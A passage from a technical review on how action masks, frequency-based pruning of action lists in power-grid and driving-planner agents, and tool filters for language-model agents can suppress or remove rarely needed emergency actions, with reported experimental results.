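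Without a mask, the probability of "descend" at usable staircases fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it remained between about 0.5 and 1. In a smaller game, MiniHack Corridor-5, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 0.09 to below 0.001 without a mask. Masking therefore protects a rare action well if the mask allows it in the states where the agent needs it.

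Masked and unmasked agents finished with similar scores. With the highest-scoring network design, unmasked agents reached 43.9 and masked agents 45.6, a difference of about 4 percent. In a simpler version of Craftax, the unmasked agents did slightly better, with 19.2 against 18.9. A designer who compared only the finished agents would not learn that one of them had been practically unable to go downstairs for a tenth of its training.

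The unmasked agents recovered because they reached staircases often enough to relearn the action's value. In an additional run, where the unmasked agent also learned to predict which actions were valid, suppression was slower, and the probability of "descend" jumped back above 0.1 between 125 and 150 million frames. Over the same period, the correlation between the network's features at usable staircases and elsewhere fell from about 0.75 to 0.3. This fits the theorem, since less overlap should mean less suppression, but the timing alone can't prove that the reduced overlap caused the recovery.

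An action that the agent first needs after training gets no such correction. Suppose the agent has 20 steps to act in an emergency. If it chooses the right action with probability 0.0001 at each step, it has a 0.2 percent chance of choosing it in time. An untrained agent choosing at random among 43 actions has a 38 percent chance. If the deployed agent always takes its most probable action, it will never choose the suppressed one. Further learning after deployment would come too late for the first emergency, though it might help in later ones.

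Games suit this kind of experiment because researchers know exactly when each action is valid, can repeat a run, and can track a probability over a billion frames without harming anyone. But "descend" differs from an emergency action. It is rare per frame, yet an agent needs it in every game that goes beyond the first floor, and using it lets the agent earn more points. An emergency stop may not be needed for thousands of episodes, and when it works, it prevents a loss without earning anything. Recovery should be harder for an action like that, but these experiments didn't test it. They also can't show how often emergencies occur in a real application, or how much damage they do, since a player who dies in Craftax can start again.

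### Agents that depend on their masks

When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks after training, the agents' average score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. The game deducts 0.1 points for each unit of health lost, so an agent that achieved nothing and lost nine units would score −0.9. Because the mask had always removed invalid actions, the network had never learned where each action worked. It still gave "descend" a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in places with no usable staircase.

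Huang and Ontañón had found a milder loss. Without masks, their agents' scores fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. Their masks covered only two of the eight parts of each command, so the agents still had to learn to avoid other invalid choices, which may have made them less dependent on the masks.

To avoid this dependence, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the network to predict which actions are valid while the true mask still controlled its choices. After training, the predictions replaced the mask. The agents then scored 43.2, slightly below the 43.9 scored by agents that had never had a mask. The predictor reached 99 percent accuracy, but high average accuracy is weak evidence that it is accurate for rarely valid actions. If an action is valid in one state in 1,000, a predictor that always labels it invalid is right 99.9 percent of the time.

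The way they trained the predictor matters here. A standard method that gives every action the same weight led to a score of only 21.2. Their better method weights each error by its effect on the current policy:

w(s, a) = π(a | s) |log π_true(a | s) − log π_pred(a | s)|

Here π_true is the policy under the true mask and π_pred is the policy under the predicted mask. For the same difference between their logarithms, an action with probability 0.5 gets 5,000 times as much weight as one with probability 0.0001. This weighting works for "descend", which a masked agent often chooses when it is valid. It may fail for an emergency stop that is always valid but the agent has never had reason to choose. Training would then put almost no weight on a wrong prediction about the stop, and the predicted mask could remove it.

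Zabounidis and colleagues advise developers to prioritise accuracy on rarely valid actions, but their formula does this only for actions that the current policy already favours. A designer could instead set a minimum weight for each action on a list of safety functions, however rarely the policy chooses it.

Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, kept every action in the agent's set because wrongly removing a valid one can irreversibly damage a policy. When the environment rejects an action, training pushes its estimated value below those of the actions that a classifier labels valid. The classifier is used only for this comparison, so its mistakes don't directly lower the value of an action that the environment has never rejected. In a maze with 15 actions, of which three worked in any given room, an ordinary learner reached the exit about 20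 percent of the time. The agent with the extra training did much better, even though its classifier was poor at first. However, an agent that always takes the action with the highest value will still ignore one that training has ranked too low, even if it is needed in an emergency.

### Masks that are too strict or out of date

Designers can also use masks to steer an agent away from valid actions they consider unwise. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated warehouse that pays for unsold stock and for sales lost when it runs out. A common rule of thumb is to order enough to bring the stock, including deliveries on the way, up to a fixed level. One mask allowed only orders close to the rule's order size, and another only orders at least that large. The table gives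 the average costs when delivery times varied.

| Cost of a lost sale | No mask | With either mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.27 | 3.56 to 3.79 |
| 4 | 8.31 | 7.93 to 8.11 |

The masks reduced costs by 2 to 5 percent when lost sales were expensive but raised them by 9 to 16 percent when lost sales were cheap, because ordering less than the masks allowed was then sometimes better. The rule of thumb approaches the best policy only as the cost of a lost sale becomes very large. A designer who tested such a mask at the higher cost and kept it after the cost fell would block actions that had become useful. The agent couldn't learn to correct the mistake, because it could never try those orders.

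A strict mask can also help an agent use a rare action effectively. In another of their simulations, a company must keep its electricity load below 1.24 units and may turn off the air conditioning in at most three of the day's 96 quarter-hours. The agent receives a reward only at the end of the day. Without a mask, it failed on all 100 test days. With a mask that allowed "off" only when the forecast load was at least 1.20, it succeeded every day with perfect forecasts and on 61 percent of days when forecast errors had a standard deviation of 0.2. The mask probably helped by keeping the agent from using its three chances when the load was well below the limit.

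But the same mask can block the action when it is needed. With errors of that size, a true load of 1.24 produces a forecast below 1.20 about 42 percent of the time. The strictest mask was still the best of those tested, so its benefit outweighed this harm. Stappert and colleagues didn't test thresholds above 1.20, where the harm might have exceeded the benefit.

Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, study an agent that must discover the mask. The agent keeps track of every possible rule that fits its attempts so far. An action is certified valid if all these rules allow it, certified invalid if they all forbid it, and uncertified if they disagree. A two-way mask can only mark an action as valid or invalid, so a designer who uses one must treat lack of evidence as either permission or a ban.

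In this model, an invalid attempt ends the episode, so trying an uncertified action can lose many points, and the agent plans where to try it. In one example, the best possible episode earns H points, and a failed attempt at the start earns nothing. The agent can also follow a safe route and try an equivalent action at the last step, which earns H − 2 points if the attempt fails and H − 1 if it succeeds. With H = 10, testing at the end loses one or two points, while a failure at the start loses all ten. A simpler, optimistic agent never takes the safe route, because it assumes that each untried action at the start will earn the full ten points.

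The model also allows the mask to change between tasks by up to a known amount. The agent then widens its set of possible rules by that amount, so some certified actions lose certification and need new tests. In 1,000 small random problems, planning where to test lost fewer points than optimism, especially when the mask changed little. The theory assumes that every attempt reveals exactly how far the action is from the boundary between valid and invalid. Few real machines give such precise feedback, but a designer could still let old bans expire when the machine or its surroundings change.

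### Measuring redundancy

Some researchers try to detect redundant actions directly. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, compare the states to which actions lead. When each action has a fixed outcome, their score for action a in state s is

η(s, a) = Σ π(b | s)

summed over all other actions b that lead to the same next state as a. If an agent presses the left horn button with probability 0.3 and the right one with probability 0.2, the left button has a score of 0.2 and the right one 0.3. An action with a unique effect scores zero, however rarely the agent chooses it.

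Predicting the next state for every action can be difficult, so the method instead trains a network to estimate which action the agent took from the states before and after a step. The method groups actions that could have caused the same change as duplicates, but leaves them all in the action set. After the agent tries one, it can learn as if it had tried the others too.

One experiment compared a bonus for varied actions with a bonus for varied outcomes. The agent started at the bottom right of a building with four rooms, and the goal was at the top left. It had one action each for up, down and left, and a number of copies of "right" that reached 35 or more. An agent that chooses evenly among 35 copies and the three other actions goes right 35 times as often as it goes left. As the number of copies grew, a standard learner with the bonus for varied actions stayed near the start and failed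 to reach the goal. The learner with the bonus for varied outcomes reached it.

In *No Prior Mask*, Zhong, Yang and Zhao (2023) mask actions that duplicate the effects of others. They learn how similar the actions' effects are without using any reward, then build the mask from those similarities. The mask therefore doesn't exclude an action just because the training task never rewarded it. They explicitly distinguish removing duplicates from removing suboptimal actions, and the learned mask can carry over to other tasks.

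These methods compare the effects of actions, which usage counts don't measure, but only in situations their data cover. If the data never include a pedal failure, a car's brake pedal and emergency brake may look like duplicates.

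## Simulated power grids and driving planners: action sets built from the most frequent choices

Simulated power grids allow a more direct test of removing actions by frequency. Designers of the agents that run these grids often let a program try every possible action, count how often each one comes out best, and keep only the actions that do so most often. The simulator can also cut power lines on command, so researchers can test how well an agent copes with the shortened list when something breaks. Driving planners raise a similar problem because many choose from a fixed list of trajectories that engineers derive from human driving, where emergency manoeuvres are rare.

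### Relieving an overloaded line

A transmission grid carries electricity between substations, where lines, generators and consumers connect. Operators can't choose which line power flows through, because it spreads over all the available routes. A line that carries more than its thermal limit overheats and sags towards the ground. If the overload lasts, protective equipment disconnects the line, and its power shifts to the remaining lines. These may then overload too, which can cause a blackout.

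Operators can pay power stations to change their output, but rearranging the connections inside a substation is cheaper. In the simulations, each substation has two busbars, which are conductors that lines, generators and consumers can connect to. Normally everything in a substation uses the same busbar. Moving some connections to the other busbar splits the substation in two and changes the routes the power can take.

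The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the number for one substation as

2ⁿ⁻¹ − (2ᵐ − 1)

where n is the number of connected elements and m is how many of them are not lines. The first term counts the ways to divide the elements between two interchangeable busbars. The second removes arrangements that leave a generator or consumer on a busbar without any line. A substation with four lines, one generator and one consumer has 32 − 3 = 29 arrangements. Each extra element roughly doubles the number, and with 17 elements the first term alone is 65,536.

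In 2019 the French grid operator RTE launched a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, to find agents that could handle a grid's many possible actions. The agent acts every five simulated minutes, and a line that stays overloaded for three steps in a row disconnects. In the 2020 robustness competition, an opposing program also disconnected lines at unpredictable moments, choosing from ten targets. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than doing nothing and 80 if it completes every scenario. The remaining 20 points reward low operating costs.

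Real operators usually follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid of N components to stay secure after the loss of any one of them, not just to keep every line below its limit now. The basic rules of the competition don't require this, so an agent can do well for a long time with layouts in which a single failure would cause a blackout.

### From 66,918 actions to 208

Binbinchen, the team that placed second in the 2020 robustness competition, built its action set from the actions a search program chose most often. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The program ran through many scenarios. Whenever a line exceeded 92.5 percent of its limit, the program simulated all 66,918 substation actions one step ahead, then carried out and recorded the one that left the lowest load on the most heavily loaded line. The team ranked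 the actions by how often they were recorded and kept the top 208, or 0.3 percent.

Cutting the set to 208 actions makes the rest of the work practical. A rule-based agent can simulate them whenever a line exceeds 90 percent of its limit, a neural network can learn to imitate that agent, and reinforcement learning can then improve the network. Many of the deleted actions were probably redundant, since a single substation accounts for more than 97.9 percent of the original set.

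But an action's number of wins is only loosely related to how much harm removing it would do. One action might lower the heaviest load to 92.8 percent when the next best would reach 92.9. Another might lower it to 95 percent when every alternative leaves a line at 120 percent and on course to be disconnected. Each counts as one win, but removing the first action would hardly matter, while removing the second could cause a blackout.

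A frequency cut-off can also remove every action in a group of similar ones. If five actions relieve the same overload almost equally well, each may be chosen a fifth of the time, and all five could fall below the cut-off even though the agent needs one of them. Binbinchen's imitation network provides some evidence that many actions are nearly interchangeable. It predicted the rule-based agent's exact choice only about 37 percent of the time, but its top 20 predictions included that choice in 92 percent of cases.

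Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, found that the runners-up carry useful information. They trained one network to imitate only the winning action and another to match a weight for every action, proportional to

exp( (1 − ρ) / 0.01 )

where ρ is the heaviest line load after the action, as a fraction of the limit. If three actions lead to loads of 0.85, 0.86 and 0.90, their weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. A count of winners would credit only the first. On a grid of 118 substations, the network trained on winners scored 38.28, about the same as the search it imitated, while the network trained on weights scored 43.84. Hassouna and colleagues used the weights to train an agent with a fixed list, but a designer could also add them up to decide which actions belong on the list.

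The count also depends on which situations the search covers. Suppose it records 100,000 dangerous moments, and a particular line is out of service in 1 in 1,000 of them. An action that is best every time this happens is counted only 100 times, and may be dropped in favor of actions that make small improvements on ordinary days. If the search disconnects the line in a tenth of the recorded moments, the same action is counted 10,000 times. Binbinchen ran a second search that deliberately disconnected important lines, and it supplied 62 of the 208 actions. A designer who prunes by frequency can therefore keep some rarely needed actions by simulating emergencies more often during the search.

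### Searching for layouts that survive a failure

Lehna and colleagues went further and searched for actions that would leave the grid secure after a failure that hadn't happened yet. Their program combines each substation action with the loss of each line in a chosen group, simulates the result, and notes the heaviest load. It then picks the action a that minimises

max ρ(a, l)

where the maximum runs over the lines l that might fail, and ρ(a, l) is the heaviest load if the agent takes action a and line l fails. The following invented example shows how this can change the choice.

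| Heaviest load | No line fails | Line 1 fails | Line 2 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 80% | 90% | 130% |
| Action B | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary search picks A because it leaves the lowest load while everything works, but the N-1 search picks B because its worst result is 98 percent, compared with 130 percent for A. Like the safe sets used in shielding, this method doesn't require an estimate of how likely each failure is, but it does require a simulator and a list of failures. It is also slow. With ten possible failures, one moment requires about 669,000 simulations, so Lehna and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to choose a smaller group of lines.

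The researchers added the 300 actions found by the N-1 search to the original 208. They then ran several agents through the 24 test scenarios of the 2020 competition with 30 random seeds.

| Agent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Rule-based, 208 actions | 38.44 |
| Rule-based, 508 actions | 41.88 |
| Rule-based, 508 actions, returns to original layout | 48.90 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning, 508 actions, returns to original layout | 49.12 |

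The added actions raised the score by 3.44 points, or 9 percent. If the two agents were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about twice in a thousand experiments (p = 0.0022).

This is good evidence that a list chosen by frequency left out something useful, but other factors may explain part of the gain. The new agent tried the 300 added actions first and turned to the old ones only if none of these was adequate, so some of the gain may come from the order. Adding any 300 sensible actions might also have helped. An agent given the next 300 most frequent winners instead would have settled this, but Lehna and colleagues didn't include one. However, the gain could have been larger compared with a list drawn only from undisturbed operation, because the original list already contained the 62 actions from the search with disconnected lines.

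In one closely examined run, the original agent often used the only action it had at a certain substation, while the agents with the longer action list never acted there. The original agent probably used that action often only because it lacked a better one.

Returning the grid to its original layout brought twice the gain of the 300 actions. The agent does this when every line is below 80 percent of its limit and a simulation shows that the change would help. Binbinchen's search could hardly have discovered the value of this step, because it recorded actions only when a line was above 92.5 percent of its limit. A count that starts only once the grid is in trouble misses actions that prepare the grid beforehand.

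The trained agent did no better than the best rule-based one (the 0.22-point difference is well within chance, p = 0.85), but it was faster because it didn't have to simulate every action on the list. In this experiment, changing the available actions and adding a simple rule for quiet periods improved the score far more than replacing the rule-based chooser with a trained network.

### How far other competitors cut

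Van der Sar and colleagues collected the action sets of many other entries. The table shows some of the most successful ones.

| Competition | Place | Substation actions kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, without attacks | 1st | 66,674 | 99.8% |
| 2020, robustness | 1st | 500, plus 232 for certain outages | 1.0% |
| 2020, robustness | 2nd | 208 | 0.3% |
| 2022, larger grid | 1st | 2,000 | 2.7% |
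| 2022, larger grid | 2nd | 314 | 0.4% |
| 2023, larger grid | 1st | 1,516 | 2.1% |

Most teams kept less than 3 percent of the actions and still did well, so agents can perform well on average after severe cuts, even when an opponent attacks the lines. The rankings can't show that the cuts were harmless, because the entries also differed in their learning methods, rules and use of power stations.

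The first entry in the table shows that severe cuts aren't always necessary. Its network outputs a description of the desired layout, with roughly one number per connected element, instead of a separate score for each of the 66,674 actions. A simple rule then decides which substation to change first. The size of the output grows in proportion to the number of elements, while the number of actions grows exponentially. Where actions have this kind of structure, a designer may be able to make learning easier by describing them better instead of deleting them. That competition had planned maintenance but no attacks, so the result doesn't show how the method handles sudden failures.

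The third-placed team in 2022 used no fixed list of actions. Each time the grid was in danger, its agent drew 1,000 random combinations of line switching and power-station adjustments, simulated them, and chose the best. No action is permanently excluded, but the method depends on many of the possible combinations being good. If 1 percent of all candidates would solve the problem, the chance that 1,000 draws contain none of them is about 0.004 percent. If only one candidate in 10,000 would, the chance rises to 90 percent. Random drawing is therefore a poor way to keep an insurance action available, though it is reasonable for handling redundant actions.

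The winner of the 2020 robustness competition dealt with rare needs more directly. Its agent normally considers 500 actions and has a separate set of 232 that it uses only when specific lines are disconnected. The extra actions don't slow down or interfere with ordinary decisions, and the agent can detect when to use them because its measurements include the state of each line. However, if a line fails that the designers didn't plan for, the agent has only the ordinary 500 actions.

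The winner of the 2021 competition also kept some actions in reserve. Its agent tries a single substation change first, then a sequence of changes. If neither works in simulation, an emergency module considers adjusting power stations and, if the grid is still about to fail, disconnecting lines. The module runs whenever the ordinary actions fail, so the designers didn't have to list the emergencies in advance. Ruling out the ordinary actions first takes time, which is acceptable when decisions are five minutes apart but might not be in a machine that has half a second to react.

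The team that took third place in 2021 kept the full action set because it didn't want to lose useful actions. A year later it cut the set to 2,000 actions and won, but it had also added a new controller for the power stations, so the win can't be attributed to the smaller set. Another group published an agent in 2024 that kept 1,080 actions, with one part trained on frequent actions and another on infrequent ones. This design addresses suppression as well as removal, because rare actions no longer share the same network weights with common ones.

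Action sets can also be reduced without counting, by deleting every layout that is obviously fragile. One such rule requires each busbar in use to have at least two lines, so that losing one doesn't cut off everything connected to it. In the substation with 29 arrangements, the rule removes the 16 that leave a busbar on a single line and keeps the other 13. On the 36-substation grid, though, it keeps 65,985 actions, or nearly 99 percent, because large substations have so many lines that most arrangements pass. This is why teams working on larger grids turned to counting how often each action was chosen as the best, which produces short lists but doesn't guarantee that every busbar in use has at least two lines.

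### One grid, with and without attacks

Van der Sar and colleagues also ran their own experiments in which they changed one design choice at a time. They used a grid of 14 substations, small enough for an agent to consider every action. One agent simulated every action on its list and chose the one that resulted in the lowest load. The table shows the share of each scenario that the agent survived with each of four lists.

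| Actions on the list | Without attacks | With attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 178 (all) | 100% | 9.6% |
| 133 | 100% | 9.0% |
| 73 | 99.7% | 9.3% |
| 9 | 52.1% | 9.9% |

Without attacks, the agent could lose more than half its actions with almost no drop in performance, but with only nine it survived barely half as long. With attacks, the nine-action list did slightly better than the full one, and agents trained by reinforcement learning with attacks showed the same pattern. An earlier team had chosen the nine actions from the list of 73 for robustness.

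This result seems to contradict the worry about missing emergency actions. An agent that always chose the best action would do at least as well with all 178 actions as with nine, so the result must come from agents choosing imperfectly. An agent that looks only one step ahead can pick a layout that relieves the overload now but fails at the next attack, and a list of robust layouts gives it fewer chances to make that mistake. But the advantage is less than half a percentage point, and every agent failed within about a tenth of the scenario. The attacks may have been too severe for any list to make much difference.

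Van der Sar and colleagues also added two simple rules to the agents. One reconnects a line that has gone out of service, and the other disconnects a line that has been overloaded for several steps. On the undisturbed grid, trained agents used these actions less than once in 200 scenarios. A designer who looked only at how often the rules were used might delete both. Among agents trained on the undisturbed grid, those with only the reconnection rule did no worse without it, but those with both rules survived 82 percent of each scenario without them, compared with 89 percent with them.

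Under attack, the agents reconnected lines three or four times per scenario. When agents that had trained under attack with the reconnection rule lost it, the share of each scenario they survived fell from 5.7 to 2.5 percent. Agents that had trained without the rule survived longer when given it afterwards, lasting 5.5 percent of each scenario instead of 3.8 percent. Disconnection remained rare, at about 0.01 uses per scenario, and adding it made no clear difference.

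These experiments come closest to isolating the effect of losing a rarely used action. Agents almost never used either action on the undisturbed grid, but once lines began to fail, removing reconnection cut survival by more than half, while removing the other action still hardly mattered. Simulated attacks revealed this difference, which did not show in the usage figures from normal operation. Because agents often needed to reconnect lines under attack, the experiment shows the effect of a change in conditions more than that of a single rare emergency.

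### Options that vanish when a line fails

An action can be on the list and still be unavailable when the agent needs it. Hassouna and colleagues found this in Grid2Op, the simulator behind the competitions. A substation action assigns a busbar to every element, including lines that are out of service. If an action assigns a busbar to a disconnected line, the simulator rejects the whole action. One failed line therefore blocked every listed action at the substations at both of its ends, where changing the layout might have been most useful.

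In effect, the simulator had an unintended action mask that applied only after a failure. Frequency statistics wouldn't reveal it, because the actions worked normally the rest of the time. Hassouna and colleagues fixed the fault by leaving disconnected lines out of each action before submitting it. They then retested an existing agent with the same training and the same 2,030 actions. Its mean score rose from 37.13 to 39.40, and its typical survival time rose from 1,160 to 1,468 of the 2,016 steps in a scenario.

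This comparison is cleaner than the one with the 300 added actions because neither the list nor the order changed, but it is less certain statistically. With 20 seeds per version and the reported spread, the difference in scores gives a p-value of about 0.07 if the runs are treated as independent. A second agent gained only 0.55 points from the same repair, possibly because it could also steer the grid towards whole layouts chosen in advance and so depended less on the blocked actions.

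Hassouna and colleagues also tried applying the N-1 rule at the moment of decision. Their best agent took its ten most promising actions, simulated each under every possible single-line failure, and picked the one with the best worst case. If every action led to an overload after at least one failure, the agent used the ordinary criterion. The mean score rose from 43.84 to 44.43, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The check can't help much if the network ranks the robust actions outside the top ten.

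They left one line out of these checks because earlier work had found that losing it always leads to a cascade within three steps, so including it would have made all actions look equally bad. A designer who measures the harm from removing an action can run into the same problem. If the agent fails in an emergency with or without the action, the action appears worthless there. Before accepting that result, the designer should check whether the full action set contains a remedy, since an earlier cut may have removed it.

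### Actions that are useful together

A search that looks only one step ahead also undervalues actions that help only in combination. Van der Sar and colleagues name this as a weakness of the usual method. For example, rearranging one substation may bring little relief until the agent has rearranged a second. The search then selects neither action, so both may be dropped from the action set.

In *HUGO*, Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2024) tested the value of combining actions on the 118-substation grid. Out of 72,957 actions, they kept the 2,000 used by the 2022 winner and 30 chosen by experts at RTE. They ran a rule-based agent through many scenarios, counted which layouts of the whole grid it settled in, and used the 500 most common as targets. When the heaviest load passed 85 percent, a new agent looked for a target that would bring it back down and made the necessary substation changes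 one at a time.

The mean score rose from 37.13 to 41.26, with no new substation actions. An agent that started at 85 percent but had no targets scored only 33.07, so acting earlier doesn't explain the gain. Most of the new agent's frequently used targets differed from the original layout at only one or two substations, but the second most common target differed at four.

This experiment also supports choosing by frequency, since the 500 targets were the most frequent ones. Here, though, a layout was counted when the agent could leave the grid alone in it, which is closer to a measure of lasting stability than a win in a one-step comparison. Frequency can be a useful guide if what is counted is close to what the designer wants. Counting this way still favours stability in the situations that occur most often.

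### Driving planners with a fixed list of trajectories

A self-driving car's planner decides where the car should be over the next few seconds. In one common design, it chooses from a fixed list of trajectories, often thousands, each a series of future positions relative to the car. Engineers build this list, or vocabulary, by cutting recordings of human driving into short pieces, grouping similar pieces, and keeping one representative of each group. On the road, a neural network scores every entry for the current scene, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The planner cannot choose a manoeuvre that resembles no entry, even when the cameras clearly show that the car needs it.

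Recorded driving consists mostly of cruising, waiting and gentle turns. Emergency stops and sudden swerves are rare. The usual grouping method, k-means clustering, chooses representative trajectories that minimise the average squared distance between each recorded trajectory and its nearest representative. If hard stops make up 1 in 10,000 recordings and lie 10 metres from the nearest representative, they add 100/10,000 = 0.01 square metres to the average. Suppose a common type of turn makes up 5 percent of the recordings, with a mean squared distance of 0.5 square metres. If a second representative halves that figure, the average falls by 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 square metres. Adding a second representative for the ordinary turn therefore reduces the average more than giving the hard stop its own.

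Clustering is still less harsh on rare actions than a count of winners, because it gives extra weight to a trajectory far from all the others. Hard stops would get the entry if they were twice as common. But the weight reflects distance in metres rather than danger, so a two-metre difference counts the same on an empty road as in front of a pedestrian.

Average displacement, the mean distance between matching points on two trajectories, measures how well a list reproduces human driving. For the 1 percent of trajectories that fit worst, it is 2.74 metres with 256 entries and 1.14 metres with 16,384. A list 64 times as long reduces the error on these unusual manoeuvres by 58 percent, or about 14 percent for each doubling. If the trend continued, halving the error again would require more than 400,000 entries.

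For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) that brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared stops after 15 metres. If the strongest braking on the list is 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 18.75 metres. Over four seconds, the average displacement between the two trajectories is about 2.3 metres, less than the error of the 256-entry list on its worst cases. If an obstacle is 17 metres ahead, the car stops in time with the stronger braking but hits the obstacle at about 16 kilometres per hour with the weaker braking. With an average displacement of 1.14 metres, the car would stop after roughly 16.8 metres, just short of the obstacle.

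We can't use this measure to work out how often a planner would crash, though. An entry that brakes harder than the human did has the same displacement as one that brakes too gently by the same amount, but only the second is likely to make the car hit something ahead. Some poorly reproduced trajectories are harmless, such as an awkward parking manoeuvre, so the 1 percent with the largest displacement may not be the ones that matter most for safety.

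Engineers can cover more manoeuvres by storing paths and speeds separately. For example, 1,000 paths and 250 speed profiles give 250,000 combinations from 1,250 stored items. The planner can then brake hard on a bend even if no recorded driver did, provided the speed list includes hard braking. The planner has to reject physically impossible combinations, such as taking a tight corner at full speed. If the speed profiles also come from clustering, hard braking may be missing from every combination.

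Another approach is to train the planner without human demonstrations, by scoring each trajectory on its simulated results, such as whether the car hits something or leaves the road. A planner that learns to imitate people will give an emergency stop a low score in most scenes because people rarely chose one, and this can keep it from choosing a stop even when the list includes one. Scoring by results removes this bias, but the planner still can't select a trajectory that isn't on the list.

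A designer could also add emergency manoeuvres by hand, much as Lehna and colleagues added actions for line failures. Stops from 20 starting speeds, with three braking strengths and five steering angles, would need 300 entries, less than 2 percent of a list of 16,384. The extra entries would give the planner more chances to brake unnecessarily, so they would also need testing in ordinary traffic.

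To measure how much leaving out such manoeuvres reduces safety, researchers would have to train the same planner with and without them, keep the rest of the list unchanged, and replay the same dangerous scenes. Comparing short lists with long ones doesn't isolate this effect, because a longer list adds thousands of ordinary trajectories along with a few emergency ones. Comparing imitation with training on simulated results doesn't either, because it changes how the planner chooses. The displacement figures show that short lists reproduce unusual driving poorly, but not how many collisions result. Accidents can provide some evidence, such as the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, which involved a car whose designers had withheld emergency braking.

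## Experiments that shorten the tool lists of language-model agents

The teams in the power-grid competitions cut their action lists once, before the agent started work. Programs that filter tools for language-model agents usually choose a new list for every request, and some do so at every step. A missing tool can therefore return at the next request or step, but only if the filter detects that the situation has changed.

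### Why a long list causes mistakes

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* that a typical tool description takes roughly 200 tokens, so 100 of them add about 20,000 tokens to the prompt. The 370 functions in their test set, taken from a public benchmark, include very similar tools, such as separate entries for calculating "area", "triangle area" and "area triangle".

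*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) measured the mistakes that agents make with a long tool list, using 100 invented tools, mostly for office work. Four language models each attempted 102 tasks, such as moving an appointment or drafting a reply. With all 100 tools on the list, they averaged 1.25 wrong calls per task and completed 83 percent of the tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed only 48 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of them. Models have improved since, so a shorter list may now add little to the success rate on tasks this simple, though it still saves tokens.

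### Choosing tools by similarity

A common filter ranks tools by how closely their descriptions match the user's request, then shows the agent the top few. It can count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In Babu and Iyer's experiment, agents that saw only the five tools whose descriptions shared the most words with the request completed 61 percent of the tasks. With ten tools they completed 72 percent, which was still less than with all 100. Leaving out a tool the agent needs can reduce task completion more than a long list does.

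Filters of this kind are poorly suited to emergencies because the user writes the request before anything has gone wrong, so a request to update a customer database doesn't mention restoring a backup. Even in routine work, a request's wording can be a poor guide to the right tool. On one benchmark, Repantis and colleagues found that matching words between requests and tools put the right tool first for only 33 percent of requests. One of the benchmark's tools, for questions about time dilation, was called "reflect_notes".

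Repantis and colleagues also studied how many tools a filter should show. A longer list is more likely to include the right tool even if the filter picks at random, so they measure success relative to chance:

log₂( observed success rate / success rate of a random list )

If one of N tools is right, a random list of K tools includes it with probability K/N. A list of 3 tools out of 500 that includes the right one therefore scores log₂(500/3), or about 7.4 bits, while a list of 100 that includes it scores about 2.3 bits. This score was the reward used to train a small program that goes down the ranking of tools and decides after each one whether to stop.

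On 600 requests from the ToolBench benchmark, each with 50 candidate tools, a fixed list of the five top-ranked tools included the right one 64.7 percent of the time. The trained program's lists averaged 4.4 tools and included the right one 61.9 percent of the time. But the fixed list missed the right tool for all 212 requests where that tool ranked sixth or lower. The trained program included it for 16.7 percent of the requests where it ranked sixth to twentieth, and for almost none where it ranked lower.

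The method gives zero reward to a list without the right tool, whether the agent needed that tool to look up a film or to stop a fraudulent payment. A designer who wants to protect insurance actions could instead weight each success by the loss it prevents.

Shorter lists made the choice easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Repantis and colleagues tested on 120 requests from the set of 370 functions.

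| | Always five tools | Varying length, 2.2 on average |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool on the list | 84.2% | 76.9% |
| Right choice when it was on the list | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| Right choice overall | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The shorter lists' advantage in the second row is partly a selection effect, because they left out the right tool mostly on harder requests. When the right tool ranked second to fifth, the model chose it 76.8 percent of the time from shorter lists that included it, compared with 60.9 percent from the longer lists. But the shorter lists included it for only 62.3 percent of these requests, so their overall success rate was about 48 percent, lower than that of the longer lists.

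### Choosing tools by preconditions and effects

Babu and Iyer's own method, Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, selects tools by the facts they need and produce rather than by wording. A developer specifies these facts for each tool. The filter tracks the known facts, searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from them to the goal, and shows the agent only the next tool in that sequence.

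If a user wants to move a dentist appointment to 4 p.m., the agent has to search the calendar for the appointment's identification number, which the update tool requires. The filter therefore shows only the search tool at first, then only the update tool. It never shows the delete tool, although that tool's wording matches the request and the agent could call it once it had the number.

The four models attempted the 102 tasks with each of six lists, making 2,448 runs.

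| Tools shown at each step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five by matching words | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Ten by matching words | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose inputs are known | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest route | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on the route | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

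The method cut token use by about 90 percent and nearly eliminated mistakes. Almost all of the benefit came from knowing the route to the goal, since showing the model every tool on that route worked just as well as showing only one. But the filter had correct descriptions of every tool and a precise statement of the goal. With only one tool listed, the model had little left to decide beyond the details of the call, so the success rate mainly measures how well the filter plans.

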